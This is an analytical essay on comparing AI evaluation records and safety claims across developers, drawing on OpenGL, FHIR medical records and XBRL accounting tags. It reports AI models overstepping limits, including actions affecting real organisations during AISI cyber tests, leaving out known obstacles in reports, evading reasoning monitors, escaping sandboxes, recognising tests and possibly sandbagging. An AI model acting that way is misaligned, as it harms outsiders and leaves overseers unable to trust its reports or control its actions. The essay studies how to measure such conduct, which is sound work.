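A reader of one of these records may not know which fields should be there. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that identifies missing fields. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and applied the tool to about 102,000 results from *Every Eval Ever*.

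The tool first works out exactly what each score measures. For example, it expands "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" into a path that identifies the MATH family of tests, the organisation that published the result, the MATH-500 version, the advanced section and the accuracy metric. It then provides four signals:

- **Reproducibility** shows which basic settings are missing. These are the temperature and length limit, and for tests of agents also the harness, the plan of the evaluation and its limits.
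- **Completeness** is the proportion of 28 fields that the benchmark's documentation and results fill.
- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or an outside party reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark.
- **Comparability** warns the reader when scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between setups or reporting parties, and lists the settings that differ.

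Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation. Every agent benchmark result lacked the plan and the limits, even though harnesses and budgets can change these scores by many points. Median completeness across benchmarks was 10.7%.

The comparability signal can rarely be applied, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of those, just over half, the scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. A handful of different answers is enough to trigger the warning on a benchmark with 100 questions, while a gap of that size on one with 10,000 questions is much more likely to come from differences in setup.

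Developers' own reports had the largest gaps. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside party. On average, the outside parties' entries had 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, while the developers' entries had none. Developers may disclose some of the missing settings in documents that the collection software did not capture, but a reader who relies on the shared records won't find them.

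The signals use a fixed list of fields. If a developer records its length limit under a custom name, the tool can't recognise it and reports the limit as missing. Reuel and colleagues don't grade developers or set a pass mark, so the only penalty is a visible gap. A format could avoid some of these false gaps with rules on how developers name custom fields and map them to the common ones.

### Names that can last

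Internet engineers have decades of experience with private fields. In 1975, Brian Harvey suggested that private additions to FTP, a system for transferring files, should start with the letter X to mark "really local idiosyncracies". Designers of email and web standards adopted similar prefixes. These prefixes were meant to keep private names from colliding with standard ones.

*Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols* (Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham, 2012) explains why marking private fields with "X-" worked badly. If a private field is useful, other people adopt it, and it may later become standard under a name without the prefix. Older programs recognize only the old name, so newer programs have to keep supporting it, and the prefix no longer shows whether a feature is experimental. For example, programs had to treat "x-gzip", a label for compressed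 web data, as equivalent to the standard "gzip".

Saint-Andre and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a field assume it may one day become standard, and choose a name that does not indicate whether it is standard. They also want registration to be simple, and required for every field that isn't purely private. A private name can include the name of the organisation that created it, much like a vendor prefix in OpenGL.

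For an evaluation record, "acme.token_budget" would therefore be a better name than "experimental.token_budget". A public registry could list the field as private now and shared later, without any change to existing files. Rivals might dislike having Acme's name in their reports, but that is a smaller problem than two names for the same quantity. If the definition changes when the field becomes standard, the field needs a new name, for the same reason that Leech wanted changed OpenGL extensions treated as new ones. Saint-Andre and colleagues add that confusing the two versions can make programs insecure.

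Registration can be quick because nobody else has to agree that the field is useful. Agreeing on a common field takes much longer. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX, a standard for listing software components, to cover AI models and datasets. The group formed in 2021, considered 103 candidate fields and released 36 of them in April 2024. By the following month it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants. It kept the number of required fields small because it valued adoption over completeness. The result has much broader support than one company's custom field, but a developer with a new kind of test in 2021 would have waited about three years for a common way to describe it.

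### Definitions and anchors

A registered name is of little use without a definition. For example, "acme.token_budget" could mean the number of tokens a model was allowed to use or the number it used, and it might or might not include failed attempts. FHIR, a format for exchanging medical records from the standards organisation HL7, requires every custom field to carry the web address of its definition, which must be available to everyone who shares the records.

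Anyone may create a FHIR extension. HL7's *Extensibility* says there is "no stigma" in using one, because a core that met every hospital's needs would be too cumbersome. HL7 also acknowledges that local extensions make data harder to exchange. A published definition explains what a field means, but somebody still has to decide what each program should do with it.

A link to the nearest common field makes that decision easier. European rules for company accounts require companies to anchor their custom tags to standard ones in this way. For example, an evaluation format might have a common field for all the tokens a model used, and Acme might add one for the tokens used in successful attempts. An anchor would record that Acme's field covers part of the common one. A program could then display the two together, but it shouldn't substitute one for the other.

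Anchors are riskier for scores. Acme might link its private test of harmful compliance to the common test, even though the private prompts are much easier to refuse. A leaderboard could then mistakenly rank Acme's private score against a rival's common one. The anchor should therefore state how the two fields differ, and programs should never merge scores just because an anchor links them. Some custom fields have no closely related common field. A score for evaluation awareness that depends on a model's internal states has little in common with accuracy or refusal rates, so linking it to either would be worse than leaving it unlinked.

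### Fields that a reader must not ignore

A program can safely ignore most custom fields. If a developer adds a field for the electricity a test used, a reader who skips it still understands the score. But some fields change what the rest of the record means. FHIR calls these "modifier extensions" and stores them separately from ordinary extensions.

HL7's example is an "anti-prescription". One clinical system uses the normal form for a prescription to record that a patient must not take a drug, and adds a custom field that reverses the meaning. A program that ignored the field would read the record as an order to give the drug. When a program encounters a modifier extension in data it wants to use, HL7 therefore gives it only these choices:

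- understand the extension and apply it
- reject the record
- show only the written summary, which must include the change in meaning
- ask a person to check the record
- attach a warning to whatever it produces from the data

Evaluation records need a similar rule. Liu and Han found that models with internet access can download the published fix for a software bug. If a custom field recorded the internet access and a leaderboard ignored that field, readers would mistake those downloads for programming skill. A leaderboard would also mislead readers if it ignored a field recording that a score is the best of five attempts, or that the scoring counted reward hacking as success. A field needs the flag if deleting the field would lead a reader to draw a false conclusion from the score.

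*Every Eval Ever* has no such flag among its top-level fields, and its proposed procedure for disputes shows why one would help. If a developer complains that a leaderboard ran an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the original record and mark it as disputed under "additional details". That preserves the history, but a program that skips custom information would present the score as undisputed. Disputes should therefore be recorded in a field that every program must read.

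A flag works only if programs check for it. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions*, a guide for people who move medical records into research databases, calls these extensions one of the "most frequently overlooked" aspects of FHIR. It describes how software that ignores them could record that a patient received oxycodone, an opioid, when the instruction was never to give it. A note that a relative had breast cancer could also put the patient into a study of people with the disease. An evaluation standard could reduce this risk by including conformance tests for software that reads records as well as software that writes them. The test for reading software would supply a record with an unknown flagged field and check that the program rejects the record or warns the user.

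OpenGL had less need for such a rule because an extension usually affected only the programs that used it. But an unfamiliar field in a results record may change the meaning of a score the reader is already using.

Developers could also abuse the flag by attaching it unnecessarily to an embarrassing result, in the hope that leaderboards would drop the result. HL7 advises avoiding modifier extensions where possible, and allows each one to affect only the part of the record that contains it. A similar limit for evaluations would let a leaderboard set aside one doubtful score and keep the rest. The leaderboard should also show that it has set the score aside, so that a developer can't use the flag to hide a bad result.

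### Custom tags in company accounts

Company accounts provide the closest empirical test of custom fields. In the XBRL format, a company attaches a tag, such as "revenue", to each figure so that software can find it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets companies create their own tags only when the standard list has no appropriate one.

This rule has not made custom tags rare. SEC staff analyses in *U.S. GAAP* (2024) put the average rate in annual reports between 16% and 21% from 2017 to 2020, depending on the year and type of company. The rate then fell or stayed level for most groups. Some custom tags describe something unusual about a business, but companies have also created tags they didn't need. The SEC acknowledges that custom tags could make companies harder to compare.

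Researchers have looked for the effects in financial analysts' forecasts of companies' earnings. They usually measure forecast error, the difference between predicted and actual earnings, and dispersion, the amount by which analysts disagree. De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011) found that companies with more comparable accounts had more analysts following them, more accurate forecasts and less disagreement. If custom tags make accounts less comparable, forecasts should get worse.

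The studies of custom tags give mixed results. In 2010, the SEC began to require detailed tags in footnotes, the notes that explain the main figures. Felo, Kim and Lim (2018), in *Can XBRL Detailed Tagging of Footnotes Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment?*, found that forecast error and dispersion fell after the change. They were less likely to fall when companies used custom footnote tags, and the researchers suggest that regulators may need to limit such tags. The requirement itself had also caused a surge in custom tags, according to an earlier version of the study, *Can Detailed Tagging of Footnotes Improve Analysts’ Forecast Accuracy and Dispersion?*

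Johnston reached a more favourable conclusion in *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* (2020). An unusual business may both need more custom tags and be harder to forecast, so a simple comparison between companies would be misleading. Johnston therefore used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of the tags from the effect of a company's circumstances. With that correction, analysts made smaller forecast errors and disagreed less about companies with more custom tags. The tags in footnotes accounted for this result. In the main financial statements, custom tags were associated with slightly larger errors and more disagreement.

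Johnston and Felo's team disagree about footnotes, perhaps partly because they asked different questions. Felo and colleagues studied what changed when detailed tagging began, and Johnston studied whether companies with more custom tags were easier to forecast. Custom tags could have weakened the early benefit of the new requirement and still have given analysts useful facts about individual companies. Johnston's correction also depends on finding a suitable instrument, something that affects the use of custom tags but doesn't otherwise affect the forecasts. The evidence is too mixed to support a ban on custom tags or to show that they are harmless.

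Colas and García Osma, in *The information costs of inconsistency and incomparability for users*, measure how typical the items in a company's accounts are. A company becomes less consistent by their measure if it reports unusual items or leaves out usual ones. Analysts were less likely to follow companies with inconsistent and incomparable accounts, and made larger errors when they did. For an evaluation record, this suggests that it matters whether a custom field adds to the common fields or replaces them.

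However, uniform fields may not always make results comparable. *Financial reporting uniformity* examines whether companies with more uniform accounts are also more comparable. It found a positive association among companies that spent heavily on research, but a negative one where managers had more discretion, possibly because managers can fit different situations into the same standard lines. Similarly, two developers might both enter "maximum tokens: 1 million" in an evaluation record, even though one applies the limit to each attempt and the other to the whole task.

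In both accounts and safety reports, a company reports on itself, has a reason to look good, and knows things about its own business or model that a standard form may not capture. Johnston's split between footnotes and main statements also roughly applies to safety reports. A developer's notes on how it ran a common test are like footnotes, while a private score that replaces the common one is more like a custom tag in the main statements. By that analogy, the notes are more likely to help and the substitute score is more likely to harm.

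The analogy is weaker for measuring the effect. Companies announce their earnings every quarter, so researchers can check thousands of forecasts against what happened. Someone who reads that a model is unlikely to help with a biological attack may never get such clear evidence of whether that was right. Even if a custom field had made readers' judgements of safety more accurate, that would be hard to show.

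Financial figures are also easier to combine than safety scores. They share a currency, and a footnote often breaks down a total from the main statements, so an analyst can add up the parts. Two safety scores may both be percentages, but adding a 1% failure rate on one test to a 3% rate on another gives a meaningless number. Financial analysts are also paid to read footnotes closely, while the policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time for technical detail. Policy staff would depend more on software to flag and explain unfamiliar fields.

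Companies add their custom tags to accounts that the law already requires them to file under detailed accounting rules. Most AI evaluation records have no comparable legal requirement or detailed rules, and rules for custom fields would do little to improve them until developers filled in the common fields.

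## Safety claims: where the comparison with OpenGL fails

A developer uses its evaluation results to make a claim about safety, such as "the risk of catastrophic harm is low". Each leading developer makes this claim under its own framework, a document that lists the dangers the company watches for and the thresholds at which it will add protection. The company also designs many of the tests used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

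### Frameworks and thresholds

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model, explains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model that reaches CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model that reaches CB-2 could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. For AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its own pace of development that it can attribute to AI. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures don't show such a doubling.

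OpenAI rates its models High or Critical in cybersecurity, in biological and chemical weapons, and in AI self-improvement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the ratings for the company's two November models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra, the stronger model, is also the first OpenAI release to reach High for self-improvement.

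Eight days before OpenAI published those ratings, Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross its own threshold for automated AI research. The two announcements do not establish that OpenAI's model is better at AI research, because the companies may have set different thresholds and neither has rated the other's model.

A threshold decision can be hard to follow even within one company. For Mythos 5.2, some of the biology evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher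 number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, readers can see that models are getting closer to the threshold but not how close they are.

The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A revision may well correct a poorly chosen threshold, but a model "below the threshold" after the change has not necessarily met the same standard as one that was below it before.

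The same report shows how much a safety claim can depend on evidence other than test scores. It argues in eight numbered claims that the risk from misalignment (aims or behaviour the developer did not intend) is low. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The claim about hidden misalignment rests partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models. Rivals lack that experience, so they would have to support the same conclusion with different evidence.

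Outside tests don't always check these decisions either. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study how the model might affect AI research. METR says it did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

### Two launches in November

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. Both companies tested whether their new models behave as intended, but with different tests.

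According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's alignment tests for Mythos 5.2 include an automated audit of the model's behaviour and checks for dishonesty, self-serving bias and escapes from a sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it from other systems).

OpenAI compares its new models with GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the new models performed about as well on most of the company's alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

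Nobody can tell from these results how often GPT-6.2 Astra would escape from Anthropic's sandbox, or how often Mythos 5.2 would leave out an obstacle in OpenAI's tests.

Similar-sounding tests can mislead readers more than plainly different ones. In September, OpenAI announced a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It measures whether a model oversteps its limits when it faces a very difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 on impossible tasks, but the two companies' tasks, limits and definitions of a violation may differ, so readers can't simply compare OpenAI's 0% with Anthropic's result.

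The companies use some of the same test materials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test in which the model should decline to exploit a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, while it works on hard problems from ExploitGym. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes ExploitGym among its tests of cyber capability. Anthropic could therefore probably run the honeypot test too if OpenAI shared the details, so technical obstacles don't seem to be the main reason the companies have no common result.

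Earlier launches followed the same pattern. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk scenarios. There are exceptions. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a prompt injection benchmark from an outside security company, Gray Swan. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in the material a model reads. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested the alignment of both companies' models.

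### One test for several developers

An outside evaluator could fill this gap by running the same scenarios on every company's models. In an invented example, an evaluator gives 25 scenarios to models from three developers, A, B and C, and counts how often each model cheats on its task. A's model cheats in 1% of runs, B's in 4% and C's in 50%. If each developer had compared its new model only with its own older ones, readers could not have learned of these differences from the launch documents.

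The small gaps are less reliable than the large ones. If each scenario has equal weight, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a cheating rate of 4%. The 3-point gap between A and B could therefore come from a single scenario, and a different choice of 25 might reverse their order. The 46-point gap between B and C would take at least 12 such scenarios, so it is much less likely to result from an unlucky selection.

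Such a test would cover only one kind of misbehaviour, and a model that rarely cheats may still be good at helping someone make a weapon. As with capability tests, the choice of harness could favour some models. Even so, a buyer who wants an agent that does its work honestly could learn more from these three numbers than from the alignment sections of three system cards.

### What California's law leaves to developers

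The most detailed study of the law on this subject, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026), examines California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) a year after it passed. SB 53 relies on companies to design and carry out appropriate risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

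California took this approach because AI changes quickly. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later, and the companies hold much of the expertise needed to produce that evidence. California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

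If the frameworks can stay general, two companies can both comply while using different thresholds, tests and definitions. An official can check whether each company's claims are true, but may be unable to tell which company's model is more dangerous. This weakens SB 53 as a source of evidence, because lawmakers writing a common rule will need to know how the same measure works across companies. But a common measure chosen in 2025 might have missed the failures discovered in 2026. The Carnegie report describes the law as a first step and calls on California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

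### A missing test leaves no visible fault

SB 53 gives AI developers some of the freedom that OpenGL gave graphics card makers, but mistakes are easier to notice in graphics. A program can detect that an extension is missing and use another method. If the programmer forgot to check, the picture usually comes out wrong or the program crashes.

A program that needs a missing OpenGL extension can fail visibly. If a developer doesn't test for some kind of harm, however, the model still works and the safety report still reads smoothly. The reader has to know which tests should be there, which is hardest for new kinds of harm.

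In June, for example, Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5 found little misaligned behaviour. On 4 August, AISI published a report on its own tests, in which it had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

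Both findings could be accurate, because the tests put the model in different situations. But a reader of the June result would have had no reason to expect the August one. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as a reason for its greater uncertainty.

OpenAI added a similar warning to its own results. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, it revised the alignment section to caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The 0% on the boundary test is a good result for that test, but readers need other evidence about situations it did not cover.

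### Who benefits from the addition

Programmers adopt a graphics extension only if it is useful to them. Nvidia had a strong incentive to make its cards look fast, and its special rendering path in Doom 3 gained speed partly by using lower precision, but the game still ran faster for players.

A safety metric can benefit the developer that wrote it without benefiting anyone else, because the developer chooses what to measure, which scenarios to use and which earlier model to compare with. Suppose a new model breaks a rule in 3% of test runs, its immediate predecessor also did so in 3%, and an older model did so in 36%. A developer that wanted good publicity could report only that the new model breaks the rule one-twelfth as often as the older one, even though it is no better than its immediate predecessor.

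OpenAI had good reason to build a test scenario from the Hugging Face incident, since a company should check whether it has fixed a known failure. But a company can also train against a known failure, and the model may then avoid that failure without becoming more reliable elsewhere. In its September revision, OpenAI therefore clarified how the test relates to the model's training and to the incident, and which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

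Some private metrics are unflattering to the companies that report them. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI disclosed that in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning, and that early versions of both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. But readers can learn little from a company's openness about one weakness about the tests it never ran.

If a graphics company exaggerated the value of an extension, programmers could run it and find out within days. Most users of an AI model will never see it in a situation where it could realistically escape a sandbox or help with an attack. They can't check a safety metric against their own experience, so a bad metric can stay in use much longer than a bad extension.

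### When a test has to stay secret

Every OpenGL extension has a public specification, and Khronos has released its conformance tests as open source. Publishing a graphics test does it little damage, because a correctly drawn picture is still correct if the driver's programmers studied the test. However, a vendor can use the same knowledge to speed up one benchmark.

An AI capability test, by contrast, loses its value if the answers reach the model's training data. For this reason, OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. In biology and cybersecurity, publishing a test might also help attackers directly, since a good question may describe a dangerous procedure.

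The need to keep test questions private is an obstacle to copying OpenGL's registry, but it doesn't justify complete secrecy. A developer could withhold the questions and still publish what skill they test, how many there are, who has seen them and how it scores the answers. OpenAI similarly says that reports should describe the tasks well enough for readers to understand which behaviours an evaluation covers.

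An outside evaluator can run one private set of questions on every company's model and get comparable results, so secrecy doesn't require each developer to have its own test. Readers can't see the questions and must trust the evaluator, which is a reason to audit the test. Brundage and colleagues note that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They suggest that companies and auditors could publish a redacted audit report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full one.

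### Models that recognise a test

Graphics drivers have recognised particular games and benchmarks, but only because programmers wrote code to do so. An AI model may recognise a test from an artificial scenario or an unlikely coincidence, even if nobody trained it to look for such signs.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had a reason to. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. The model's reasoning traces make those scores less reassuring. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in runs without the incentive.

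OpenAI describes these results in its playbook and concludes that readers should take both into account. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it doesn't hide its abilities or because it suspected that Apollo was testing its honesty, and the scores can't show which.

Newer models also show such signs. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a rate of about 29% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The rate was higher in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those where a model might resist shutdown.

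These percentages, together with the 43% for Mythos 5.2, may look like points on one rising line, but each counts something different:

| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 29% | Mythos Preview | Transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests in which the model privately considered that it was in a test |
| 43% | Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts in which Anthropic's tools connected internal signs of awareness with a concrete choice |
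| 52% | GPT-5.5 | Apollo's samples with moderate or stronger signs of awareness in the reasoning |

Even Anthropic's two figures measure different things. The figure for Mythos 5.2 is stricter in one respect, because it counts awareness only when it is connected with something the model did, while the figure for Mythos Preview includes transcripts in which the model only considered the possibility. This measurement should help readers correct other scores, but it comes in several incompatible versions.

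How much correction a score needs depends on whether awareness changes behaviour. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Let x be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and y its rate in the others. The test then reports:

observed rate = a·x + (1 − a)·y

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and suspects it is being tested in 90% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, it also misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the misbehavior comes from the other 10% of tests, and the rate in those is 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 10%. If the model suspected only 43% of tests, the same calculation would give 1.75%. The observed 1% could therefore be about right or far too low as an estimate of unsuspecting behavior, and the possible error is much larger at 90% awareness than at 43%.

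No one has shown that Mythos 5.2 is the extreme case of a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test. A model can mention that a situation might be a test and still act as it otherwise would, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages that consistency. But cheema finds that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers therefore have an estimate of a, but almost no way to separate x from y.

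Carmack suspected Nvidia's driver of recognising Doom 3 because the speed fell when he made harmless changes to a shader. AI evaluators can similarly try changing the details that make a scenario look artificial. This is harder with a model because nobody has a full list of the cues that affect its behaviour, and a change that hides one may introduce another. Deeper access to the model helps, as the reasoning traces did with GPT-5.5.

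### Harm to people who did not choose the product

Someone who buys a bad graphics card gets slow games or wrong colours. The buyer can complain, return the card and choose another make next time, which gives the maker a reason to improve. Most of the harm falls on the buyer. Aircraft displays are an exception, which is why OpenGL SC has much stricter rules.

Much of the harm from an AI model can fall on people other than its buyer. The people and organisations that Mythos 5 affected during AISI's tests were not buyers choosing between products. A criminal who attacks a hospital with a model's help will be satisfied with the model. A buyer may not notice that a model has weak safeguards, or may prefer it because it refuses less often.

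One of the main defences of the freedom to extend OpenGL was that programmers could ignore bad extensions and buyers could punish companies whose additions caused trouble. This defence is weaker for safety claims, because customers can't respond reliably to harm they neither see nor bear. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to examine them. The case for a common safety test is therefore stronger than the case for a common graphics test, even if both would cost developers the same amount.

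### In defence of separate tests

A developer could object that nobody needs to rank models by safety. If the aim is to stop models from helping novices make known weapons, each model can be judged on whether it can give that help, regardless of how its rivals score. A regulator could hold every company to that threshold without publishing a ranking.

This is right about rankings, but the companies would still need to measure the same thing in the same way. Even a seemingly absolute threshold, such as Anthropic's twofold acceleration in AI research, depends on how a company measures acceleration. Days before the launch of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold. If two companies adopted the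 same twofold limit but measured acceleration differently, one could pass at a level that the other would have to report as a failure.

Another argument for separate tests is that developers have an incentive to train for a single fixed test. The risk is serious, since Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models can learn to favour what they predict their grader will reward. A company that must report its score on 25 known scenarios may get very good at those 25. If each developer has its own tests, no single set becomes the target for the whole industry.

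However, a developer that writes a private test knows it better than any rival does and can most easily train against it, even by accident. The best protection is a test that the model's developer has never seen. The argument for private tests therefore supports outside evaluators who keep their questions secret and change them regularly, and gives much less support to tests that developers write for themselves.

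The best argument for separate tests is that products carry different risks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work. A test of how well the biology safeguards resist the general public matters a great deal for Fable and much less for Mythos. OpenAI also tests how its models answer users under 18, but requiring that test would make little sense for a model sold only to banks. A common list of tests that covered every case would be very long, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one product.

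That is a good reason to allow additional tests, but it doesn't explain the lack of common ones. Cheating, hidden obstacles and sandbox escapes can occur in almost any product that lets a model act on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents to similar customers, who would benefit from seeing both agents tested with the same opportunities to misbehave.

### Comparing audits instead of scores

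If the scores can't be compared, it may still be possible to compare how thoroughly someone has checked them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The most thorough current practice, with more reliance on what the company provides | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
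| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller check of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose developer A claims that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and developer B claims that its model never left a sandbox. The two claims have no common scale. But if A's claim was audited at AAL-1 and B's at AAL-2, a reader knows that B's auditor took less on trust. An insurer could use this to decide how much weight to give each claim, though it still couldn't tell which model was safer.

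An assurance level describes how certain an audit's conclusions are, not how safe the model is. An AAL-2 audit might leave little doubt that a model is dangerous, while an AAL-1 audit of a safer model leaves some questions open. Companies may be tempted to advertise the level as if it were a safety rating, just as they can advertise access, so the level should always appear with the audit's conclusions.

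The proposal also addresses some problems with private metrics. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria, so that they don't merely confirm the numbers a company has selected. Audits should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI, although a single audit may focus on some of these. An auditor would then be more likely to ask why a developer never tested for one of these dangers. Reports would follow a standard structure, with the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them.

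A level can become out of date because developers change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. An audit of Mythos 5.1 would not automatically cover Mythos 5.2, and a new safety filter might also require a new check.

METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows why a label for an assessment's depth would be useful. METR (2026) based its pre-release summary on ordinary API access and information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR then published a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information, and it directs readers there for its broader view. A press release could describe either assessment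 as "independently evaluated by METR". An assurance level would help readers tell them apart, provided that auditors agreed on what each level requires.

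## Who writes the core and who may add to it

Auditors can agree on what an assurance level requires, and developers on what a common test measures, only if some body writes the agreement down. For OpenGL that was the Architecture Review Board, which controlled the core while any vendor could extend it alone. At least five bodies could play a similar role for AI evaluation:

| Body | Members | Who decides | What it produces | Developers' own additions |
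|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appia Foundation | 13 companies at launch, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Not stated in the launch announcement | Open specifications, divided into modules | Not stated in the launch announcement |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Not announced | Standards for tests and incident reports, certification of auditors | Not announced |
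| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Members develop guidance together | Best-practice guides | Allowed, because the guides don't bind anyone |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | An office of the US Commerce Department | The department | Tests of models, technical guidance | Allowed, because the guidance is voluntary |
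| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | The Commission | Checks on compliance with the AI Act | Allowed, but the developer may have to justify them |

### Where the five bodies stand

Appia is the closest to a conventional standards body. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched it on 17 June to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Its first members include AI developers and chip, telecoms and payment companies, but not Anthropic.

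Appia's specifications will come in modules, and a company will need to meet only those that fit its role. Suppose OpenAI shows that a model conforms to a module on misuse, and a bank builds a loan assistant with that model. The bank can reuse OpenAI's evidence and test only what it has added. This saves work, but any score from OpenAI's own harness included in that evidence would also reach people who know less about how OpenAI obtained it. Appia therefore especially needs a rule on additions to its specifications.

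The Standards Authority for Frontier AI doesn't exist yet. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that talks to create it began after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led testing body in July. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. No launch had been reported by early December.

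The model for the authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA answers to the SEC, which approves its rules, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has explained how the new authority would enforce its standards, and a developer that disliked a rule might leave, as Apple left OpenGL.

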